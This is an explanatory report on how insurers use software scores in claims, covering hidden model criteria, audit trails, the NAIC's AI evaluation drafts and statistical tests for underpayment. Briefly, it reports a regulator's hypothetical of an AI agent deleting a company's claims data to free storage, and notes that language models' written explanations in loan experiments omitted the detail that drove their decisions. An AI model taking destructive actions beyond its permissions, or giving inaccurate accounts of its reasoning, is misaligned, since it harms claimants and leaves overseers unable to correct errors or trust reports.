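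The comparison with adjusters also gives insurers only limited support, because an adjuster's discretion has limits. She may choose between two conflicting repair estimates, but she may not take 10% off a payment because the claimant can't spell, and a supervisor who found out should correct it. If adjusters may not knowingly use a factor, it is hard to see why an insurer should be allowed to use it unknowingly through a model.

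### Reasons a claimant can answer

If an insurer says that a pipe had been leaking for months, the homeowner can get a plumber to examine it, but she can't contest a factor that neither she nor the adjuster knows about. Even if she finds out what the factor was, she may have nothing to disprove, for example if it was that other people settled for less. Whether the law requires the insurer to tell her its reasons is a separate question, but the insurer can't explain a reason it doesn't know.

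Fraud is the best argument for letting insurers act on criteria that nobody specified. Insurers can't list every kind of fraud in advance, because fraudsters change their methods, and a published list would help them. A model might flag 30 claims for ruined carpets as similar before any investigator could explain how they are alike. The GDPR's preamble, which the CJEU quotes, also lists fraud monitoring as a purpose for which the law may authorize automated decisions.

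This justifies using an unspecified pattern to find suspicious claims, but it is a much weaker justification for refusing them. If investigators can't identify anything specific wrong with a claim, the pattern is the only reason left to refuse it, and most of the flagged claims in the earlier fraud example were honest.

### Using the criterion only to start a review

One middle position is to let an insurer use an unspecified criterion to send a claim for review or to pay it faster, but not to reduce the payment. Any reduction would need a reason that a person found in the policy or in the facts of the loss. This would keep most of the value of fraud detection without requiring the insurer to understand every weight in its model.

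A review isn't neutral. Suppose careful reviewers find a valid reason, such as a missing receipt or a small mistake in an estimate, to deduct $500 from 20% of the claims they open, no matter who filed them. Suppose also that a model sends 60% of claims from one neighborhood to review and 10% from another.

| | Neighborhood A | Neighborhood B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims sent to review | 60% | 10% |
| Claims that lose $500 | 12% | 2% |
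| Average loss per claim | $60 | $10 |

Every deduction has a valid reason, and no reviewer treats the neighborhoods differently. People in neighborhood A still lose six times as much on average, because of a criterion that was only supposed to start a review.

A high risk score based on an unspecified criterion gives the reviewer nothing in particular to look for, so she may search the whole file until she finds a problem. With an ordinary flag, such as a reused photograph, she knows what to check and can stop once the claimant explains it.

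In its draft on public benefits, the European Commission would similarly treat a fraud flag as high-risk even if a human case handler takes over, because the flag determines whether the application faces "further scrutiny, delay, suspension or potential refusal". That reasoning applies equally to claims made to private insurers, although the Commission does not extend it to them.

Paying some claims faster is usually harmless. If a model picks out 60 of 100 claims for payment within a day and the other 40 take as long as before, nobody is worse off. But the insurer may then employ fewer adjusters, since the easy claims no longer need them. If the other 40 claims then take six weeks instead of three, the criterion has indirectly delayed them.

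The middle position is still the most reasonable one, provided that the insurer limits the harm a review can do to an honest claimant. Otherwise, sending a claim to review can become a slower way of reducing the payment. As with any fraud flag, the insurer should review the claim quickly and pay the undisputed part. It should also hide the score from reviewers and have them check some claims that the model did not select, so that small deductions don't fall only on the claimants it selected.

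### A water-damage claim after renewal

In a hypothetical case, a homeowner has been with the same insurer for six years. Nineteen days after she renews her policy, a hose bursts behind her washing machine and ruins the kitchen floor. Her contractor's estimate comes to $14,000 after the deductible, and the adjuster finds no mistakes in it.

The insurer's software recommends $11,900. It learned from past settlements, in which similar claims filed within 30 days of renewal settled for 15% less than others. Nobody specified the renewal date as a criterion. The adjuster sees only the recommended figure and offers that amount.

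The policy does not reduce payments because a customer has just renewed, so the factor is not a policy term. If she had added cover for burst hoses at renewal and the policy had excluded the first 30 days, the date would matter because of a condition she could have read. The insurer would then owe her nothing for the hose, so a 15% cut would still be wrong.

The date could still be evidence about something in the policy. Some people may discover an old leak, increase their cover at renewal and then claim. Suppose 10 out of 100 claims soon after renewal involve old damage that the policy excludes, and the other 90 are worth $14,000 each. The insurer owes $1.26 million. If it pays all 100 people $12,600 each, it spends the same total, but every payment is wrong, because 90 people get $1,400 too little and 10 get $12,600 they aren't owed.

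The date therefore gives the insurer a reason to look at the hose. If the rubber has split and the floorboards show no rot, the adjuster knows far more about this leak than she could infer from the date, and she has no reason left to suspect old damage.

The reason the earlier claims settled for less is also unclear. Some customers may have chosen a higher deductible when they renewed, in which case their lower payments were correct and have no bearing on a customer whose deductible stayed the same. Others may have accepted less because they were afraid of losing a policy they had just paid for. Or earlier adjusters may have distrusted such claims and offered less, in which case the model has learned to reproduce their lower offers.

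All of these explanations produce low settlements, so checking the model against settlements can't distinguish them. The insurer could compare repair bills instead. If repairs averaged $13,900 for kitchens flooded soon after renewal and $14,000 for other kitchens, nearly all of the 15% gap came from how people settled rather than from the damage. If the repairs really were 15% cheaper, the factor might help the insurer decide how much to set aside before anyone had inspected the kitchen, but it would add little once the adjuster had a sound estimate for this floor.

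Finally, the insurer should write the reason down. A truthful letter would say that the insurer took off $2,100 because other people who claimed soon after renewal had accepted less. Few insurers would send that letter, and the homeowner could not rebut it. "Our valuation reflects comparable claims" sounds better but omits the comparison that reduced her payout. An insurer probably shouldn't pay less for a reason it would be embarrassed to state, though being able to state a reason doesn't make it a good one.

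The factor does not justify reducing this payment. The adjuster should check whether anything in the policy or the kitchen accounts for the $2,100 reduction. If she finds nothing, the insurer should pay $14,000.

### Where the law is silent

The homeowner would have a reasonable case for the $2,100 in a US court, because the insurer promised to pay for the repairs. Whether using the hidden factor is itself a breach is less clear. Under the Sixth Circuit's reasoning in Clippinger's case, an insurer promises to pay a certain amount but doesn't promise to calculate it by a particular method. If the contractor had overcharged by $2,100, the insurer would have paid the right amount for a bad reason, and the homeowner would have no claim.

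State laws that require individualized evaluation of claims, like those in the UnitedHealth case, look more promising. Medicare preemption doesn't apply to a home insurance policy, and an offer based on what other people accepted is hard to call individualized. But the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed the lawsuit's claims under those laws without deciding whether a prediction from similar cases meets the standard. Whether a policyholder can sue under such a law also varies. The parties disputed whether Minnesota's law allows it, and the judge thought it probably does but did not have to decide.

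In Europe, the AI Act's high-risk duties would not apply to her claim because it concerns home insurance. Article 22 of the GDPR might apply if the insurer's adjusters nearly always offered what the software recommended. She could then ask for a person to reconsider the offer, but that person might find nothing wrong with the same recommendation.

The rules also give insurers a reason not to check which criteria their models use. An insurer that discovers that the renewal date lowers its offers must either remove the factor or have somebody choose to keep it, and that person can be asked to defend the choice. An insurer that never checks can truthfully say that nobody decided to pay these customers less. The GDPR's requirement to demonstrate that data are relevant puts some pressure on insurers to check. The US rules on human decision-makers put much less, because an insurer can have a physician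 sign every denial without finding out what its model has learned.

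## How do insurers and regulators audit these systems?

If an insurer doesn't check which criteria its software uses, an internal auditor or a regulator may have to. Neither can check much without a record of what happened to individual claims.

### The record of one claim

Suppose the van owner's insurer uses a language model to summarize the injured driver's medical records. An adjuster enters injury codes from the summary, and a valuation program turns them into a range for her pain and suffering. The summary leaves out the numbness in her hand. An audit trail, which is a record that lets someone reconstruct a decision afterwards, might look like this:

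| Part of the record | Entry for the driver's claim |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 46 pages of medical records, the generated summary, and the adjuster's injury codes |
| Versions | Summary model 3.2, prompt 12, and the valuation curve from March |
| Score | $6,400 to $8,000 |
| Threshold | A supervisor must approve any offer above $8,000 |
| Human action | The adjuster opened the summary but not the records, and offered $7,000 |
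| Reason given | Soft-tissue injury with no lasting symptoms |
| Later correction | Her lawyer sent a nerve test, the adjuster changed the code, the range rose to $9,600–$12,000, and the insurer paid $11,000 |

A reviewer can use this record to trace the low offer to the summary rather than the curve. The prompt number also helps other claimants. If the insurer used prompt 12 on 3,000 claims, it can compare those summaries with the original records and reopen any claim with the same omission, including those from people who had no lawyer. If the insurer had kept only the latest code and the final payment, the file would show a nerve injury and a payment of $11,000, with no sign of a mistake.

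Auditors need to know more than which version of a model an insurer used. According to the NAIC's minutes, Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best told regulators in August 2026 that a modern AI system may also include the prompt, the information it retrieves, its memory, its tools and its permissions. He cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which models did 59% better at simulated cyberattacks when given ten times the computing budget, without being retrained. An insurer could likewise change how a claims system behaves without changing the model, and a log of model versions would not record the change.

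Even a complete audit trail has limits. If the driver never told her doctor about the numbness, every entry would look sound despite the omission. If a model learned its own weights, the trail contains the inputs and the score but may not show which input lowered the score. Reasons that a language model wrote for the file need particular caution, because the models' explanations in the loan experiments often omitted the detail that had changed their decision.

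### What internal checks can miss

An insurer's staff should validate a model before relying on it and at intervals afterwards. They might run 5,000 closed claims through an injury model and compare its values with what the insurer paid. This can catch a model that is erratic or does badly on a certain kind of injury, but it won't reveal that the payments themselves were too low. Validators from outside the development team will miss this too if they use the same payments as their standard.

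Updates need a separate procedure, usually called change control. The insurer decides in advance which changes require new tests, such as a new version from the vendor or a shift of more than 3% in average payments. Five updates that each lower payments by 2.5% would stay below that limit and trigger no test, but together they lower payments by about 12%. Comparing each update with the original version as well as the previous one would solve that problem. But if the procedure covers only software, a new savings target or a staff cut that leaves adjusters less time for each file will not trigger a test.

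Override records show how often staff depart from the score, in which direction and why. A low override rate, such as 2%, is hard to interpret because the scores may be good, or the adjusters may be too busy or too nervous to disagree. The insurer could find out by adding 100 files with deliberately wrong scores to the adjusters' normal work, then correcting the scores before paying any of those claims. Adjusters who catch 80 of the errors are reading the files, while those who catch five are mostly approving whatever the software recommends.

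An adjuster can also avoid an override by changing the entries until the program produces the desired figure, which ISO claimed Colossus users had learned to do. The final score then matches the payment, and the log shows the changes only if it keeps the earlier entries.

Independent review, in which someone outside the claims department rereads a sample of files, is the check most likely to find the numbness missing from the claim summary. The reviewer has to read the medical records, because the summary and the injury code match. The sample also has to be large enough. If the insurer wrongly reduced 2% of its claims, a random sample of 50 files has a 36% chance of including none of them. With 200 files, that chance drops to about 2%.

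### Evidence beyond a written policy

An insurer can describe all of these checks in a policy without carrying out any of them. Imsirovic's presentation was mostly about how to tell whether an insurer does what its policy describes. AM Best has a financial reason to care, since claims errors can lead to wrong payments, misstated reserves and lawsuits. He said the talk did not change AM Best's rating criteria or create a formal way to assess AI governance.

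Imsirovic wanted insurers to be able to produce an inventory of their AI systems, listing the decisions each one affects and how much it can do on its own. He also wanted them to have records of the tests and approvals before launch, and of how they responded when monitoring later found a problem, for example by adjusting a threshold, restricting the model's use or adding human review. He considered a monitoring dashboard weak evidence if it never led to any change.

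For human oversight, he looked for a case where a person had challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. An insurer should also be able to notice when a vendor changes the system, test the effect, and shut the system down or restore a safe version. For agentic systems, he also looked for tests of the system's permissions and for logs detailed enough to reconstruct its actions.

These questions are good because an insurer can't answer them with a policy document. However, one example of an override is weak evidence that staff review the software's decisions. An insurer that processes a million claims a year could find one even if nearly all staff approved the software's output without looking. The example is stronger evidence if the examiner picks the week or the office it comes from.

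Rolling back the software protects only future claimants. If a faulty update lowers 400 offers over three weeks, the insurer still needs the audit trail to find the people it underpaid. Gennady Stolyarov, the Nevada regulator, raised a worse possibility at the same meeting: an AI agent trying to be helpful could permanently delete the company's claims information to free up storage. Without a separate copy, the insurer would be unable to correct its mistakes.

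Imsirovic cited a review in which the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England examined more than 177,000 tools for AI agents. The number of servers that let agents make payments had risen from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. The review covered tools from software developers in general, so it doesn't show how many insurers let agents pay claims.

Doug Ommen, Iowa's insurance commissioner, asked whether insurers were starting to put their procedures in writing. Imsirovic replied that he had not seen much documentation and that most of what he knew came from conversations. The most consistent answer he got to questions about governance was that a human is in the loop. AM Best doesn't collect this information systematically, so his remark is only an impression.

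Knowing that a person is involved is of little use without details, since a doctor was also involved in Cigna's batch denials. Where the output matters, Imsirovic would check whether the reviewer has enough information, time and authority to question it. In the driver's claim, the adjuster had the authority to offer more but worked from a summary that left out the symptom.

He thought insurers most needed to improve how they organize work around these tools. A company may test a tool with a few people and let its use spread without changing the process around it. For example, five adjusters might start using a summary tool while still reading the medical records, and eventually fifty might use it without reading them.

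### The NAIC's model bulletin

US regulators set expectations for insurers before they had a standard way to check whether insurers met them. At its Fall 2023 meeting, the NAIC adopted the Model Bulletin on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers. Sidley's *Regulatory Update* describes it as an interpretive bulletin that each state's insurance department could consider adopting for insurers based in that state.

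The NAIC bulletin clarifies that existing insurance laws apply to AI systems and sets expectations for governance, documentation, testing and vendor oversight, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* (2026). An insurer's own controls and procedures for using AI responsibly are called its AIS Program.

About 24 states had adopted the bulletin by March 2026. An NAIC representative said about half the states had adopted it "in full or in part" (Hilton, 2026, *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*). States that adopted only part of it may expect different things of insurers. In states that haven't adopted it, insurers must still follow ordinary claims-handling laws.

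### The AI Risk Evaluation Supplement

The NAIC's working group on AI drafted a set of questions that examiners can use to check what insurers do. The group first called the set the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, then renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose. States can use it within an examination or send it to an insurer as a separate questionnaire. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* says the supplement is not a certification program, a rating system or a new law.

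The Supplement has four optional exhibits. In version 5.0, which the NAIC published on August 31, 2026, they covered the following:

| Exhibit | What the insurer provides | What a regulator could learn about claims |
|---|---|---|
| A | Counts of AI systems and models in each part of the business | How many models affect claims, fraud detection and prior authorization |
| B | Its AIS Program, as a narrative or a checklist | How it finds and fixes errors and tracks complaints |
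| C | Details of each high-risk model | Version, purpose, known limits, last test date, and how it checks compliance with claims settlement laws |
| D | The data each model uses, and their source | Whether a model uses race, household composition, voice analysis or medical data |

For systems that affect consumers, the narrative form of Exhibit B requires the insurer to discuss whether a human is in the loop, whether the system handles a high volume of transactions, and whether the company cut staff when it introduced the system. An insurer that removed half its reviewers would find it harder to show that the rest have time to question the score.

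Exhibit A also includes a count of models with a "direct consumer impact," such as those that affect claim denials and settlements. The definition leaves out "support" systems, which only provide information, so they appear only in the total number of systems. Most of the home insurers' models for estimating losses from images are support systems.

Most of the questions in Exhibit C might also not apply to a program like Colossus, because they are about AI models. The draft defines a model as something that learns from data, so Colossus may well count as an AI system but not as an AI model.

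The insurer decides which of its models are high-risk. To limit this discretion, version 5.0 lets regulators request the insurer's risk assessment and a list of its models with their inherent risk, meaning the risk before any controls. This requirement is sensible because an insurer could otherwise rate a claims model as low-risk on the grounds that a person reviews its output, and the examiner might never ask how good that review is.

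### The 12-state pilot

The NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) describes a trial planned for January to September 2026 in ten states: Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. The trial began in March, according to the NAIC's later minutes, and California and Louisiana also joined.

The states were to focus on insurers based in their own territory, and on high-risk systems rather than routine office software. Some added the questions to examinations they had already planned, while others sent them separately. Officials compared experiences almost every week. Each state could change the questions to suit its own examinations, which will make the answers harder to compare.

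The answers are confidential under each state's rules. In a public update in August, Nathan Houdek, the Wisconsin commissioner who chairs the working group, described how states had used the questions but not what they had learned about any insurer's claims systems. *What to Do If You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, calls the pilot partly a "de facto early exam-style inquiry" that may influence which risks regulators examine later.

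### Objections and revised drafts

*NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025) reports that trade groups were already criticizing the project heavily in December 2025. The NAIC's drafting notes, published in early 2026, credit industry groups with several edits. Drafters limited some questions to "material" systems and removed the word "indirectly" where insurers had to describe what their systems affect.

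These small edits could matter to claimants. An insurer might argue that a model like EviCore's, which selects requests for human review, affects denials only indirectly. In version 5.0, materiality means the dollar amount that would influence an examiner's view of the insurer's financial position. A model that takes $500 off each of 4,000 claims reduces payouts by $2 million, which hardly affects the finances of a company that pays out billions. Version 5.0 counts models that affect consumers separately from those that affect finances, but it puts a field for the materiality threshold at the top of the form for both.

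The working group took comments on version 5.0 until September 29, then on version 6.0 until October 30. The second round drew more than 20 letters from trade associations, vendors and AI-governance consultants, The Legal 500 reports. Version 7.0 followed in November, with changes that point in both directions:

| Change in version 7.0 | Likely effect on a review of claims systems |
|---|---|
| Guidance on human reviewers' authority, qualifications and override rates | "A human is in the loop" is no longer a sufficient answer |
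| Requests for supporting documents throughout | Examiners rely less on the insurer's own description |
| Prior authorization named as a direct consumer impact | Health insurers have less room to leave it out |
| Question about testing for proxies removed | Examiners have to raise the issue themselves |
| Data exhibit limited to high-risk models | Examiners learn less about models that the insurer rates lower |
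| Rule-based systems and some statistical models can be left out altogether | Older injury-valuation programs may escape review |

The guidance on human review is the most useful change. Examiners should consider whether reviewers can reverse a decision, whether overrides occur and are recorded, and whether the reviewers are qualified to judge the tool. Under version 7.0, examiners would have clear reason to question Cigna's batch denials, even though a doctor signed every one.

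Removing the question about proxies is the worst change for claimants. Testing for proxies is one of the few ways to find out that a factor such as a missing phone number stands in for disability or a low chance of appeal. An insurer that has never run such a test now has less reason to expect an examiner to ask about it.

Version 6.0 let regulators excuse generalized linear models only from Exhibits B to D. The industry wanted the wider exclusion in version 7.0 to be automatic, but the working group left it to each regulator. The group also refused to limit the definition of an adverse consumer impact to effects that violate regulatory standards, as version 5.0 had done in its definition of an adverse outcome. Leaving that limit out is better, because an examiner often can't know whether a low payment was unlawful before investigating it.

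Several commenters proposed formal rules on how much evidence is enough. The working group declined to add them and referred examiners to the NAIC's existing handbooks. One examiner might therefore accept a written account of how overrides work, while another might ask for the records of 100 overrides.

The working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's Fall National Meeting, which took place in Dallas from November 14 to 17, 2026, according to Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026). The Legal 500's article is dated November 18 but still describes adoption as a plan, so it doesn't show whether the NAIC adopted the draft. Even if it did, the exhibits would be optional for states.

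### Colorado and Europe

Colorado took part in the pilot and, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, is the only state to impose new requirements through legislation. The article adds that Colorado has yet to adopt implementing rules and that the state's overall approach to AI is uncertain. Because the article doesn't identify the law or mention claims, it is weak evidence that Colorado audits claim scores more closely than other states do.

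Imsirovic said recent work by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, takes a risk-based and proportionate approach to AI governance. This means stronger controls where a mistake would do more harm. He considered the NAIC's model bulletin consistent with this principle. How much such an approach protects claimants depends largely on whose harm is counted. A $2,000 error on one injury claim is small for the insurer but may be several weeks' wages for the claimant.

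### Auditing documents and auditing payments

An insurer can do well on a governance audit and badly on a payment audit, or the reverse. The governance audit examines whether the insurer has suitable controls and uses them, while the payment audit examines whether claimants received what the insurer owed them.

An insurer could pass a governance audit and still underpay thousands of people. For example, it might have listed, tested and approved all 20 of its claims models, but use an injury curve that is 10% too low, an error the tests missed because they compared the curve with past settlements. A small insurer with experienced adjusters but no written program could fail the same audit even if it paid every claim correctly.

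| Regime | Governance | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| NAIC model bulletin | Sets expectations for controls, testing and vendors | Does not itself test payments |
| NAIC Supplement | Collects answers and documents about systems, controls and data | Not directly, but an examiner can go on to check claims |
| Allstate examination, 2009–2010 | Reviewed tuning and management oversight | Analyzed claims data but no individual files |
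| FCA review of vehicle valuations | Looked at deductions, incentives and record-keeping | Compared average settlements with guide prices and later secured compensation |

EIOPA's work, as Imsirovic described it, also focuses on governance. Auditing governance lets examiners review a company's controls without reopening thousands of claims, and better controls may prevent an error that a payment audit would find only years later. But a governance audit can miss low payments like those the FCA found by comparing settlements with guide prices.

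No exhibit in version 5.0 includes a request for claim files or for a comparison of scores with payments. Regulators can add their own questions and already have the authority to examine how insurers handle claims. An examiner who learns from Exhibit C that an injury model changed in March could ask for 200 claims from before the change and 200 from after, with the medical records, scores, overrides and payments for each. An insurer that has overwritten the earlier entries and scores couldn't provide them, even if its AIS Program is thorough.

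## What test would show that a score underpays?

An examiner who obtains claim files still needs a way to tell which payments were too low. Appeals are a limited test, even though someone has already reconsidered those decisions, because few people appeal and those who do are not a random sample of the people who lost money.

### Why appeals mislead

The plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuit allege in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* that the program has a 90% error rate, which is their estimate of how often challenged denials are reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

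Suppose both figures apply to 100,000 denials. Patients appeal 200 of them and win 180. If every appeal ruling is right, 180 of those 200 denials were wrong and 20 were right. Nobody has reconsidered the other 99,800, so the total number of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 180, if all of the others were right, to 99,980, if all of them were wrong. The true error rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%, and nothing in the figures makes 90% more likely than 10%.

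The evidence for these figures is also weak. The 0.2% comes from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021*, which covers plans that people buy on the federal marketplace, not Medicare Advantage. Only about 2% of the denials in that data concerned medical necessity, so most were unlike a decision to end a nursing stay. Insurers also upheld 59% of the denials that marketplace customers appealed, so they lost far fewer than 90%. The plaintiffs plead the 90% "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but don't know it firsthand. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegation and adds that the figure appears to relate to the whole Medicare Advantage market.

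Better appeal figures still don't show how many denials were wrong. At the rates HHS OIG found for skilled nursing (18% of denials appealed, 95% of those reversed), 100,000 denials would lead to 17,100 reversals and 900 denials upheld. The other 82,000 were never appealed and could be right or wrong, so the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 17,100 to 99,100. Even this range assumes that insurers reverse only the denials that were wrong. According to the American Hospital Association, some reversal rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86%. That gap could reflect differences in how often the first decision was wrong, who appealed, or how readily each insurer reverses its decisions.

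### What a random sample adds

Suppose an auditor instead picks 400 of the 100,000 denials at random and has doctors reread the files. If the doctors find that 120 were wrong, the estimated error rate is 30%, give or take about 4.5 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 400)), so probably between 25,500 and 34,500 of the denials were wrong. These 400 files are more informative than 18,000 appeals because they include people who never appealed.

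The reviewers must not see the score, the insurer's decision or its reasons. A doctor who reads that the software forecast 17 days may look for reasons to stay close to 17, or to move away from it if they distrust the software. The auditor should mix in approved claims so that reviewers can't assume every file ended in a denial. For an injury claim, the reviewer should write down a value before learning what the insurer offered. If the reviewers' values average $10,400 and the insurer's payments average $9,600, the insurer underpaid by an average of $800 per claim.

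Reviewers will sometimes disagree, so two of them should read each file separately. Suppose they both find the denial wrong in 90 cases, both find it right in 250 and disagree on 60. A third reviewer, who doesn't know how the others voted, decides those 60 and finds 30 of the denials wrong, which gives the total of 120. The auditor should publish the number of disputed cases as well as the total, because the error rate could be anywhere from 22.5% to 37.5% depending on how those cases are decided. That range is wider than the sampling error, and sampling more files wouldn't narrow it.

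### The inspector general's sample

The closest real example is HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the study of 2019 denials behind the 13% figure mentioned earlier. Investigators randomly sampled 500 denials from one week at 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers and dropped 70 that didn't qualify. Experts in Medicare's rules reviewed the remaining 430, and physicians also judged medical necessity in 162 of them.

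| | Prior authorization denials | Payment denials |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the final sample | 247 | 183 |
| Requests that met the rules | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 8.9% to 19.3% | 11.7% to 26.8% |
| Met the rules, and the insurer reversed the denial within three months | 2.8% | 6.3% |

After three months, insurers had corrected only about a fifth of the wrongful prior authorization denials. An earlier report from the same office found that insurers reversed about 75% of the denials that people appealed from 2014 to 2016. The years differ, but anyone who used that 75% as the error rate for all denials would have overestimated the rate several times over.

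The reviewers saw the insurer's justification, so the review was not blind. One physician could usually decide that a service was unnecessary, but a panel of three had to agree that it was necessary. This rule favored the insurers, so the 13% may be somewhat low.

ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, called the results misleading because insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018. That approval rate is compatible with 13% of denials being wrong, which would mean that insurers wrongly refuse about 0.7% of all requests (13% of the 5% they deny). The HHS Office of Inspector General calculated that this would come to almost 85,000 requests a year at the 15 insurers.

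The study tested denials regardless of cause. One insurer, following its own written rule, refused a $112 walker because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Another refused a $108 payment because of a programming error, which it noticed only when the investigators asked for the file. It said the same error might have affected 163 other payment requests.

To test a score this way, an auditor would need the score for every sampled claim. Nobody seems to have published a blind review of payments that an injury-valuation program influenced, and the regulators who examined Allstate did not read individual files. Medicare's audits include samples of denials, but as of 2022 CMS did not use them to calculate how often insurers were wrong.

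### Finding out whether the score was the cause

A random sample can show that payments are too low without showing why. The adjusters might have underpaid the same claims without any software. Four other designs look for the effect of the score:

| Design | Data needed | What it can't show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after, with a control group | Payments from both periods, at an insurer that adopted the software and one that didn't | Whether the earlier payments were right |
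| Just above and below a threshold | Exact scores, the threshold, and payments on many claims | The effect on claims with much higher or lower scores |
| Paired claims | Access to the software as the insurer uses it | Whether either version gets the right value |
| Group disparities | Payments, the facts of each loss, and each claimant's group | Underpayment that affects every group equally |

### Before and after, with a control group

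Suppose the average nursing stay falls from 20 days to 16 after an insurer adopts a forecasting program. At a similar insurer without the program, it falls from 20 to 18. The program probably caused two days of the four-day drop, and something else caused the other two. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if stays at both insurers would have changed by the same amount without the program.

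*Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries* applies this method to nearly 3.5 million hospitalizations in 2015 and 2021. Average nursing stays fell by 6.3 days more in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare, from a base of 35.5 days. Medicare Advantage patients did not become less likely to enter a nursing facility relative to traditional Medicare patients. We would expect these results if insurers were ending stays sooner instead of refusing admission, but the study compared types of coverage, not insurers with and without a particular program. UnitedHealthcare also only began moving this work to naviHealth in 2021, the later of the two years studied.

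Shorter stays may also have been the right length. Home Health Line's *Study compares post-acute care results among MA, traditional Medicare patients* (2025) reports that readmissions were 1.5% lower and deaths 0.3% lower in Medicare Advantage. This is decent evidence that the shorter stays did not cause widespread medical harm, but weaker evidence that insurers paid what they owed, because a patient who used her savings to pay for three more weeks of care would count as a good outcome.

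Figures from a single year are even weaker evidence. AHCA/NCAL's *MedPAC Data Shows Lower SNF Use Among Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries* reports 43 skilled nursing facility stays per 1,000 Medicare Advantage members, compared with 53 per 1,000 in traditional Medicare. AHCA/NCAL represents nursing homes, which earn more when stays are longer, but it acknowledges that the difference could reflect either efficiency or reduced access.

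A better template for testing naviHealth's nH Predict is a study of Medicare's three-day rule, which requires patients to spend three days in a hospital before Medicare covers a nursing facility. According to Penn LDI (2023), the study compared Medicare Advantage plans that dropped the rule with plans that kept it. In the plans that dropped it, hospital stays became 0.7 days shorter, and nursing facility stays became neither longer nor more common. Researchers could similarly compare insurers that hired naviHealth with insurers that didn't, but no published study seems to have done so.

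The Senate subcommittee's figures allow a rough test. From 2020 to 2022, the denial rate for skilled nursing rose by 8.5 percentage points at UnitedHealthcare and 0.7 at CVS. The 7.8-point difference includes the effects of naviHealth and anything else that changed only at UnitedHealthcare. But before the handover, UnitedHealthcare's rate was already climbing while CVS's barely moved, so the whole difference can't be attributed to naviHealth.

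### Claims on either side of a threshold

Suppose an insurer sends every claim scoring above 80 to investigators. Claims scoring 80 and 81 are probably much alike, but the insurer refers only those at 81. If claims at 80 receive $9,200 on average and claims at 81 receive $8,500, then with enough claims the $700 difference is a good estimate of how much a referral reduces the payout near the threshold. Researchers call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

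Some of the $700 could be fraud that the investigators caught. To separate this from underpayment, an auditor could have blind reviewers value the claims in both groups. If their average is $9,200 for both groups, the referral is causing the insurer to underpay by $700 on average.

The design fails if somebody can move claims across the cutoff. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) advises researchers to find out whether people can appeal a score and how often they succeed, and warns that there may also be informal ways to change it. An adjuster who trusts a claimant might correct an entry to bring the score down from 81 to 80. The claims at 80 would then include more that adjusters believed. Unusually many claims at 80 and unusually few at 81 would be a warning sign.

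Staff discretion is easier to deal with. *Legal aid eligibility and court outcomes* (2026) applies the design to a public benefit with an income limit of $400 a week, where some applicants above the limit still receive help. Researchers divide the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in the share treated. Suppose crossing the fraud threshold raises the chance of an investigation from 10% to 80%, and the average payment falls by $490. An investigation then reduces the payment by $490 ÷ 0.7 = $700 on average, for claims where crossing the threshold determined whether they were investigated.

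Many claim scores change as documents arrive. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) examines the problem this creates in hospital alerts. A patient's highest score shows whether she ever triggered an alert, but the care that follows an alert can change her later scores. In insurance, an investigation may turn up a document that raises a claim from 82 to 95, while a similar claim stays at 79 because nobody investigated it. An auditor could instead compare claims by their first scores and treat those that cross the threshold later like the exceptions in legal aid.

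Some scores are too coarse for this method. *Algorithm as Experiment* (2021), which covers rules for hospital funding and welfare as well as risk scores, gives the example of a decision tree with three possible outcomes. Similarly, if a fraud program returns only "low", "medium" or "high", there are no claims just above or just below a cutoff to compare.

No one seems to have published a threshold test of an insurance claim score. EviCore's "dial", its adjustable threshold for review, is a promising place to try one. If the company raised the threshold from 75% to 95% in March, requests scoring 85% would have been approved automatically in February but sent to a reviewer in April. Requests scoring 97% would have been approved automatically in both months, so they could be the control group. EviCore would have to disclose the scores and the date of each threshold change.

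### Paired claims

Paired tests, like those described earlier for complaints and loan applications, are the most direct way to find out whether a particular detail changes a score. An auditor could run 500 injury claims through the software, then change only the claimant's zip code and run them again. If the average value falls by $180, while rerunning the unchanged claims moves it by only $20, the zip code affects the value the software assigns.

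Young and Matthews propose a protocol based on their tests of models' pain treatment decisions. They recommend using several names for each group, because the one apparent pattern in their smaller study depended on a single name. They would count each medical case once, however often the model answers it, because a thousand answers about six patients are still evidence about only six patients. They also want researchers to report the smallest effect the test could have detected, since a finding of "no difference" means little for claims if the test would have missed a $500 gap.

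Their protocol calls for a separate audit of each configuration in use, so an insurer that changes its model or prompt would have to repeat the test. They suggest adding dialect, stigmatizing language and notes of realistic length to the test, since a name is only one way a record reveals who someone is.

A paired test can miss a program that undervalues everyone. If an injury is worth $10,000 and the software returns $8,000 for both versions of the claim, the software passes the test even though the claimant loses $2,000. The test also checks only the score, so it can't detect an adjuster who offers less to one of the two claimants. There seems to be no published paired test of a claim score in use at an insurer, although insurers could run one fairly cheaply on old files.

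### Disparities between groups

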